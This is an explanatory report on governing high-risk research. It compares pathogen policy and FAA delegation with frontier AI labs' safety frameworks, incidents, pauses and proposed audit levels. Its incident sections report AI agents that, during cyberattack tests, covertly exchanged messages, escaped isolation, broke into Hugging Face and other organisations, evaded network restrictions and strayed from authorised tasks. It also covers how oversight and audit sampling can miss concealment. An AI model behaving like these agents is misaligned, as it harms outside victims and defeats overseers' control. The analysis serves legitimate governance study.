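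ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal office for health emergency preparedness, describes the earlier policies as "complex and subjective" and the new one as a single, clear standard. Having one policy is certainly simpler, but it is doubtful that the standard is any clearer. The government says it has moved from lists to risk, and reviewers now have to distinguish a "substantial risk" of an outcome from a "non-trivial likelihood" of one. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who has long criticised this kind of research, defends the change in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He argues that no set of lists can cover everything biologists might do, so somebody has to think about the uncertain cases. He is right about lists, but relying on judgement lets two honest panels reach different answers.

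Other specialists object to the ban itself. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease and biosafety experts argue that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy allows the development of vaccines and other countermeasures, so the dispute is largely about how much preparatory research the ban covers.

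The policy also does little to cover institutions without federal funding. An institution that takes federal money must identify and report dangerous work it funds from other sources, but one that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. Executive Order 14292 had called for a strategy within 180 days on research without federal funding, as Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* explains. The 2026 policy still leaves the question to a working group and states that stopping all such research would need new legislation.

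The long transition also delayed research. In July, NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects flagged as potentially dangerous would remain paused until it had set its requirements. The agencies have until 18 October to create the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. A rule that requires permission blocks every project it covers until someone can grant that permission, including projects that a reviewer would have approved.

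### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

Aircraft makers need the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. Congress allows the FAA to delegate parts of this work to qualified private individuals. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA authorises a manufacturer to set up a unit of employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf but are paid by the manufacturer.

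The manufacturer first writes certification plans, which list the safety rules that apply to each part of the aircraft and the tests or analyses that will show compliance. The FAA decides which plans to review itself. For the others, members of the unit examine the evidence and decide whether the design complies. The FAA then issues the certificate for the whole design. The scheme is tiered because, in principle, the FAA keeps the new and critical features for its own engineers and delegates the familiar ones.

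Boeing's 737 MAX tested that principle. Software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had eventually delegated 79 of the design's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 review by American and foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software about four times as powerful partway through development. Different FAA specialists received fragments of information about it, so nobody at the agency worked out what the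 final version could do.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put more weight on conflicts of interest in its final report of September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The same worry applies to auditors paid by the company they check. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request, so giving the agency every decision would not have removed Boeing's influence.

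### Reform without abolition

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and to assign them advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with these company employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS, and the FAA can't delegate certain decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

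The case for keeping delegation was partly practical. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Manufacturers' engineers also know the designs best, and FAA engineers would still depend on their data. In January 2020, an advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Department after the crashes concluded that the system was sound and should be improved rather than replaced. Flying had become very safe under delegation, which supports that conclusion, although better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed.

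The FAA can also withdraw part of a delegation. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and FAA inspectors took over. It let Boeing resume some of this work in September 2025, more than a year after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight and revealed new faults in production. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer lose self-governance and earn it back one task at a time.

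### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson from the 737 MAX is about changes made after approval. Boeing's engineers altered a feature that reviewers thought they understood, and the people who needed to look at it again did not have complete information. AI developers change their systems far more often than aircraft makers do. If an internal board has approved an AI agent that can start small training runs, a decision to let it start large ones should reopen the approval, and the board should see all the agent's permissions, not only the latest change.

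NIH's draft sensibly sends unfamiliar work to higher-level review until someone has experience with it. Under NIH's current Guidelines, a proposed experiment can skip the director's review if NIH decides it is equivalent to one the director has already approved. An AI regulator could build similar precedents by publishing its decisions, so that the tenth request to run a certain kind of test took days instead of months. Local committees could handle routine cases, and China already sends some AI research to institutional ethics committees.

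The way these fields classify risk is much harder to copy. A biologist can look up a virus's risk group before ordering a sample, and an aircraft engineer can specify how strong a wing must be before anyone builds it, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that developers and policymakers still lack clear, consistent boundaries for the abilities that pose the greatest biological risks.

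A model's abilities also depend on who uses it and with what tools. Chan and colleagues describe a trial with 153 participants in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' performance on laboratory tasks. In another study, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they show why a regulator that assigned models to risk groups, as it would viruses, would also have to specify the user, the task and the software around the model.

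Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting biological data into five levels based on what a model could learn from it. Regulators could then list the restricted data before a model is trained. The lowest level would cover the vast majority of data and carry no restrictions. The highest would include data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily or evade immunity. The idea has some experimental support, because two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of training.

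Restricting data only works if people can't obtain it elsewhere. Researchers later trained Evo 2 further on data from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues treat this as support for controlling data, since adding the missing data produced the ability. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same study that leaving data out of the original training isn't enough. Both readings are reasonable, and together they imply that a regulator would also have to control later training. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models learned to generalise well from limited kinds of data. A list of dangerous data would be even harder to write for a general-purpose model, whose skill at hacking may come from the same code that makes it a good programmer.

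The 2026 pathogen policy mostly avoids this problem by applying when scientists propose to make a dangerous organism. They can design one on a computer without breaking the funding ban, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government will have an interagency group monitor AI's role in biology but will not ban its use. Checking at the point when scientists propose to make the organism is sensible because a laboratory has to turn the design into something harmful. An AI agent that can attack computer networks has no equivalent step, because the finished software is already dangerous.

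Biology and aviation regulators also have leverage that would be hard to reproduce in AI. NIH can make its rules a condition of grants, and the FAA controls whether an aircraft can carry passengers. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so rules tied to federal funding would not cover most frontier AI work. A certificate like the FAA's, required only at release, would not cover systems that developers deploy only internally.

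## What does self-governance involve, and how well has it worked?

Most frontier AI research doesn't depend on a grant or certificate that public authorities could withhold, so developers still make most of the decisions about it. This self-governance works only if a company notices trouble in its own research and stops when it should.

### Frameworks and the tests that trigger them

Most safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments, which tie particular safeguards to particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

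In a post assessing the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing staff to build better safeguards. To meet its own standard for weapons risks, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It put the whole set of safeguards into use in May 2025. Because the company writes the standard, it can also meet it partly by changing it. That same month, it amended the standard so that its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, according to the change log on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

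The commitments depend on companies running tests on time and running them well. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its latest round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

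Even well-run tests can fail to settle how risky a model is. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company says it has applied the stricter safeguards in such cases.

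### Who can stop the work?

Someone must have the authority to act on a bad result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this authority to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant development and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that also oversees the company.

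OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of members of its nonprofit's board, can require safety measures and halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up a model at other times, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony appears in a critical report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. The campaign calls the testimony encouraging but points out that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee used its powers.

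Many banks organise such roles in three "lines of defence", a model that spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The first line is the people who do the work, who also manage its risks. The second is a separate risk team that advises and challenges them. The third is the internal auditors, who check both groups and report to the board of directors, so that the executives they examine don't control what the board hears. The model makes clear who is supposed to check whom, but there is little good evidence on whether it reduces risk.

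Suppose an AI company is halfway through a long training run when a routine test shows that the model is much better at breaking into computer networks than anyone forecast. The company's framework requires stronger security for a model with this ability, which won't be ready for a month. Stopping the run would leave computers idle at a cost of, say, $1 million a day.

The research lead sees the result first and has to report it. In a well-designed system, she can also pause the run without asking anyone. The risk team then repeats the test with better tools and more attempts, in case the score was a fluke, and checks which security measures are already working. The team recommends stopping, but the research lead thinks the run could continue safely with the model cut off from outside networks. The disagreement goes to the officer responsible for the framework and the chief executive, who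 choose to continue with the model cut off and retested every three days.

Internal auditors later examine how the company made and carried out this decision. They check whether the risk team saw all the results, whether engineers cut off the network, and whether anyone ran the tests every three days. If they find that two tests never took place, they tell the board, which can order the run to stop or, in an extreme case, replace the chief executive.

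The structure depends on information reaching the right people. If the research lead dismisses the first score as a glitch, the risk team has nothing to review. Directors work part-time and rely heavily on executives for information, so they need their own auditors. A worrying result should also pause the run by default, because if the run continues until everyone agrees to stop it, any delay in deciding keeps it going.

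### Reporting problems

An engineer who believes a manager has buried a test result needs a way to report it without going through that manager. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously and choose who receives the report, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

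The board receives a summary of these reports every quarter and must hear promptly about any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk. Telling the public is optional. The policy also provides for regular internal reviews and, about once a year, an outside review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The outside review does not assess whether those procedures kept anyone safe. The policy's governance section does not mention an internal audit team that reports to the board.

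### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

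Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

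These conditions will rarely be easy to verify, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. The promises also do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous test results made it hard to convince the public that action was needed, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

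In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part critique, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In the second part, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". This fairly describes its safety goals, which Anthropic itself calls nonbinding, but the new version also added some duties. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, and if it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other companies already create, the board and the trust must both approve.

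Anthropic publishes each version of the policy, so outsiders could check this change better than almost anything else in the record, though not whether competition had really made the old pledge unworkable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months, so an auditor would have to establish which version was in force on the day of each decision.

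### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 took part in the attack.

Not For Private Gain's timeline shows that OpenAI staff had several chances to intervene. In May, a team noticed that agents were communicating but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face the following weekend.

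OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but the software did not run on these tests. The company took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI published its own account on 21 July.

Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Campaigners wrote it with hindsight, and a large company must see many strange but harmless events in its computer systems. But several of the most damaging details come from OpenAI's own technical report, and the crash on 4 July was hard to overlook. In terms of the three lines, the people closest to the work saw the warning signs, but nobody with enough authority and understanding acted on them. It is still not public whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier problems. Not For Private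 Gain found no evidence that this committee of part-time directors had its own oversight staff.

Outsiders could verify an unusual amount about the attack because the victim published its own account and OpenAI let METR and another research group investigate. But they could not have done so in June, when the information might have prevented it.

OpenAI's written rules had also fallen behind its models. Its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and calls for a review at least once a year. OpenAI had postponed writing the safeguards for models at the Critical level, intending to add them before any model reached it. By September 2026 it had designated a model called Astra as Critical for cyberattacks but had not updated the framework, so staff had to choose the precautions as they went along.

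OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU rules. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, it largely covers models that OpenAI releases, while the Preparedness Framework also covers internal ones. It also omits the older document's commitment to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI can face penalties under California's law for breaking the newer document, so the commitment to stop development, which matters most for research, has less legal force.

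### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's account, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company had misconfigured the tests, so models that should have been isolated could reach outside systems. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so three months or more may have passed before the public learned of the earliest breach.

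Anthropic's controls failed at a more basic level than OpenAI's, since a routine check of the network connection before each test could have prevented the breaches. Anthropic did review its past tests and publish what it found. But outsiders had to rely on the company for the number of incidents, because a victim can confirm a break-in to its own systems but can't tell how many other tests had the same fault. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

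### When companies did stop

Both companies then slowed their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that, for two weeks, it had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

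In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Shelving a finished model delays or loses revenue, so this is probably the strongest evidence that a worrying test result can change a company's plans.

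Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November. It moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, suspended general releases of new advanced models, and reassigned technical staff to safety and security work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on later models. Dario Amodei called the training delay a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic may extend the delay.

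Outsiders could confirm very little of this. They can see that a company has not released a model, but not what its tests found, which only the company knows. They could not tell from the announcements which computing jobs had stopped during the training pauses, or what Anthropic counted as a higher-risk environment. News reports also disagreed on what had prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India pointed to an agent that got around network restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

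All these pauses also came after the Hugging Face attack, when the companies were under heavy public scrutiny. They show that executives can stop work, but they are weaker evidence of whether a company would do so when nobody outside knew about a problem. Kolter's testimony is better evidence on that point, because the delays he described came before the attack.

### Scoring companies against their promises

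Several groups have tried to measure self-governance more systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments that companies made to the US government in 2023 into a detailed scoring rubric, then looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%.

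*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored the contents of companies' safety frameworks. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 51%, almost triple the implied median of about 18%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, but they would still meet only about half of the criteria. The study did not check whether companies had kept their commitments.

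The newest of these assessments is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. It combines risk assessment, governance, transparency and other subjects into one grade for each company. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that none of the nine companies did better than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

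The index describes company frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own controls (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This objection is reasonable for a grade of products, but weaker for research a company does before publishing anything.

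Companies score well in these studies for what they publish. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, OpenAI's agents were already exchanging messages that the company had noticed but not understood. A researcher working from public documents could not have known about these messages, or that the monitoring software was not running. OpenAI's 83% score is therefore compatible with its failures in July, because the study measured public evidence of compliance and the failures were not publicly visible.

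The Midas Project, a watchdog group, instead records individual changes and violations. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it reports that companies seem to set aside their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. One of its examples is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The claim by some critics that the release broke California's law remains an allegation. A list of violations can't show how often companies keep their commitments, because it leaves out releases that went as promised.

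### Does stopping alone help?

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pledge applies to any company that governs itself. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful developer also loses the advanced models it needs for safety research, and with them some of its influence over the industry. A pause by one developer could therefore leave the world less safe.

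How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts and how close the competitors are. A company with a three-month lead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead, but one with a two-week lead can't, even though its model may be just as dangerous. This reasoning also depends on the company using its position well if it continues, and every competitor can believe that it would. The argument has little bearing on most of the failures of 2026, because checking a network connection or turning on monitoring software takes hardly any time.

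There is little evidence on what pausing costs a company. Amodei said that putting safety first had led to "costly delays" in launching models. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the November announcement, which came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. One day's trading shows little about how a company would fare after a year's pause, or after a pause during which a competitor released something much better. The pauses so far have lasted weeks, so the argument about long ones is untested.

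Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made its original commitments, defends starting with weak rules, arguing that early, imperfect commitments improve through use because companies only learn which ones work by trying to follow them. Some of Anthropic's revisions fit this description. In April 2026 it clarified its threshold for AI research after readers pointed out that the wording could refer either to faster progress in AI or to more productive researchers. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

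The new safety goals can also be specific enough to test. In February Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways past its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, almost three months early, though it judged its own success.

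Removing the pause pledge is harder to describe as an improvement. Karnofsky supported the removal, and according to Zvi he now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Experience can show that a rule is unworkable, but a company under commercial pressure will also find a demanding rule unworkable, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. A revision that makes a promise easier to check is more convincing than one that relaxes it.

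Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties govern all frontier developers, decide which of them must make a case that their systems are safe, and judge whether each case is good enough. A rule that bound every competitor would remove most of the disadvantage of stopping. In his November essay, Amodei went beyond the voluntary accord that leading companies had signed at the White House by calling for mandatory outside testing and risk assessments of models that companies use only internally. He also suggested that a law start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successors, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying on its own.

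## How does an independent audit of an AI laboratory work?

The warning signs before the Hugging Face attack were in OpenAI's internal messages, server logs and monitoring settings, which nobody outside the company could read. An independent auditor would read such records. Brundage and colleagues give the fullest description of how this could work in AI, most of which is a proposal for future audits. When they published it in January 2026, they knew of only a few early reviews that met even their lowest standard.

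### The steps of an audit

For the moderate-risk project in which a company lets an AI agent edit experimental code and start small training runs, an audit would begin with an agreement on which claims the auditor will check. "The agent is safe" is too vague to audit, but an outsider can confirm or refute that from January to March the company logged everything the agent did and a manager approved each new permission.

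Auditors can take their standard from the company's own policies, the law or good industry practice. No set of audit criteria for frontier AI is both detailed and widely accepted, so auditors will have to write some of their own. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their tests, and what would count as passing, before they see any results. Otherwise they might loosen the criteria once they know how the company did.

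The company and the auditor then agree on the audit's scope and what the auditor may see. The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. A single audit can cover less, as long as the report lists what was left out and why. The auditor should be free to choose the methods and widen the inquiry if something suspicious turns up, because a company that sets the scope too narrowly could keep every promise within it even though the real danger is outside it.

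Auditors can have roughly three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send it questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as its written reasoning or samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and training data. Auditors also need versions of the model without its safeguards, to see how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed.

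Companies can protect their secrets by having auditors work on site, giving them monitored computers, or dividing the most sensitive material among several people. The auditor's tests also need protection, because a company that sees the questions could train its next model to answer them. The company should therefore agree not to keep the questions or train on them. Auditors can also hide distinctive "canary" text in their tests and later check whether a model has learned it.

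Auditors also need enough time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the non-profit SecureBio had four business days to test the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra before its public release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations follow, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

The auditor gathers evidence from the models, training records, logs, staff interviews and board papers. Comparing these sources is often more useful than reading any one of them. Suppose the logs show that an AI agent received 40 new permissions, but the company's records contain only 31 approvals. Engineers might say in interviews that managers approved the other nine in conversation, or that nobody did. The auditor would then check messages from that time for evidence of either account.

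The auditor tests the company's evidence by repeating a sample of its evaluations, trying to get past its safeguards, and confirming that the model supplied for the audit is the one the company uses. For the research agent, the auditor might pick some logged actions that should have triggered an alarm, then check whether it went off and how staff responded.

The company sees a draft of the audit report before it is final. It can correct factual errors and supply evidence that the auditor missed, and its objections go on the record along with the auditor's answers. If they still disagree, an arbitrator can settle the dispute without holding up the rest of the audit. This stage puts the auditor's independence at risk because a company can present an unwelcome judgement as a factual error. A record of each change at least lets an oversight body see what the company asked for.

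The final report gives the auditor's conclusions, how much confidence they deserve, the reasoning behind them and any reservations. It also has to disclose where the company refused access. If the company had no good reason to refuse, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The board and senior executives would receive the whole report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

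The report should also list the changes that would invalidate its conclusions. For the research agent, these might include switching to a newer model, letting the agent start large training runs, or turning off part of the monitoring. One proposal is to review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review events such as training runs and serious incidents when they happen, and use software to watch for changes that can occur at any time. There is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to invalidate a finding. If the threshold is too low, the company will be under constant audit, and if it is too high, the company could rely on a certificate for a system that has since changed substantially.

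### Why audit the company as well as the model?

An auditor can reach a correct conclusion about one model and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it could happen.

The auditor might examine a well-guarded public model and miss the less restricted version that staff use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an audit that covered only ChatGPT would have missed those agents.

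The same model can also become more dangerous when the company changes the software around it, such as by adding a tool, loosening a filter or changing its instructions. Some dangers appear only when harmless parts work together. For example, a model might refuse to write a whole piece of attack software but supply each component in a separate conversation, and an agent could then assemble them.

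Security creates a similar problem. A company might protect its public service well but leave the servers that store its model's weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to the authors.

They therefore want the lead auditor to examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its AI systems. Records of how the company used its chips can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what pressure they were under, helps the auditor decide how much to trust it.

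Auditing a whole company is slower and more expensive than auditing a single model, and it exposes more secrets. It also requires expertise in security, organisational behaviour and biology that few teams have, so the lead auditor would have to hire specialists. A narrow audit is still useful if its report is clear about its limits, but customers and politicians may misread "the auditors found no problems with this model" as "this company is safe".

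### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they must take on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Reliance on the company's word | Ability to catch deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, some of its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Heavy | Can't detect deliberate concealment |
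| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, computing records, decision records and staff from several departments | Some; conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Can catch selective reporting of test results, but not sophisticated fraud or a hidden training run |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine any decision | Little | Can catch most concealment, but not a company that has compromised the monitoring itself |
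| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Almost none | Can catch a well-resourced company that is actively trying to cheat |

Suppose the company with the research agent claims that its monitoring software has run without interruption. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly rely on a written statement saying so. At AAL-2, the auditor would check a sample of the logs and ask engineers what happens when the software crashes. At AAL-3, the auditor would receive a signal whenever the monitoring stopped. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume the company might be faking the signal and examine the hardware that produces it.

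The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an example, they define a leading company as one that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect secrets and standardise methods. They then considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

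Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. An audit at either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

AAL-1, the recommended minimum, is too weak for a tiered scheme that relies on later checks, because the auditor learns how the company handled one system but very little about its other internal work. The auditor needs AAL-2 to test whether a company followed its own rules for moderate-risk research. An AAL-2 auditor could also notice that the company had labelled a high-risk project as moderate, provided the project was in the records. Finding a project the company had hidden would require AAL-3. The audits available in early 2026 would therefore probably not have caught a company that lied to avoid asking for permission.

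### How many records should an auditor check?

A busy research agent might produce a million log entries in three months, far more than an auditor can read, so the auditor takes a sample. The size of the sample depends on how rare a violation the auditor wants to find.

Suppose that a share *p* of the entries show the agent doing something the company's rules forbid. The chance that one randomly chosen entry is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, the auditor needs this second figure to be no more than 5%, which gives

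*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

If 1% of the entries are violations, the auditor needs to read 299 entries. If 0.1% are, the auditor needs to read 2,995. The required sample is about three divided by the share of violations, so finding a problem that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much reading.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor recognises only half, the share of entries the auditor would flag falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the sample has to grow to about 5,990. The larger sample makes up for the misses only if they are random. A reviewer who never recognises a certain kind of sabotaged code will miss it however many entries are sampled.

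An auditor who finds no violations in a sample of 2,995 entries can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all entries are violations, but a log of a million entries could still contain nearly 1,000. If the agent had copied the company's weights to an outside machine and left a single entry, the sample would have had about a 0.3% chance of including it. Sampling is a good way to find careless habits, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous act, so the company also needs software that screens every entry.

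The entries also have to come from the whole period. If all the violations happened on two days of a 90-day quarter, an auditor who read every entry from five randomly chosen days would miss both bad days about 89% of the time, despite reading more than 5% of the log.

The calculation depends on every entry being equally likely to be selected. If the company chooses the sample, it can leave out the violations, and then the chance of finding one is zero however many entries it hands over. Even an honest company could bias the sample, for example by choosing "typical" days and leaving out a weekend when systems failed.

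Letting the auditor choose solves only part of the problem, because the company still supplies the list. The list will omit deleted entries and anything the agent did while logging was off. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and consider it one of the main obstacles to the top two assurance levels. They point out that a thief could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

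One remedy is to compare the list with a source that is harder to edit. Suppose the company's chips ran for 10 million hours in a quarter, but the jobs on its list add up to only 9.4 million. The auditor would ask what the chips did for the other 600,000 hours. This accounting is technically difficult and much better at exposing a large hidden training run than a small change such as switching off a filter. The paper also proposes paying rewards to employees who report hidden work, since they may know about something that left no record.

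### How much access is enough?

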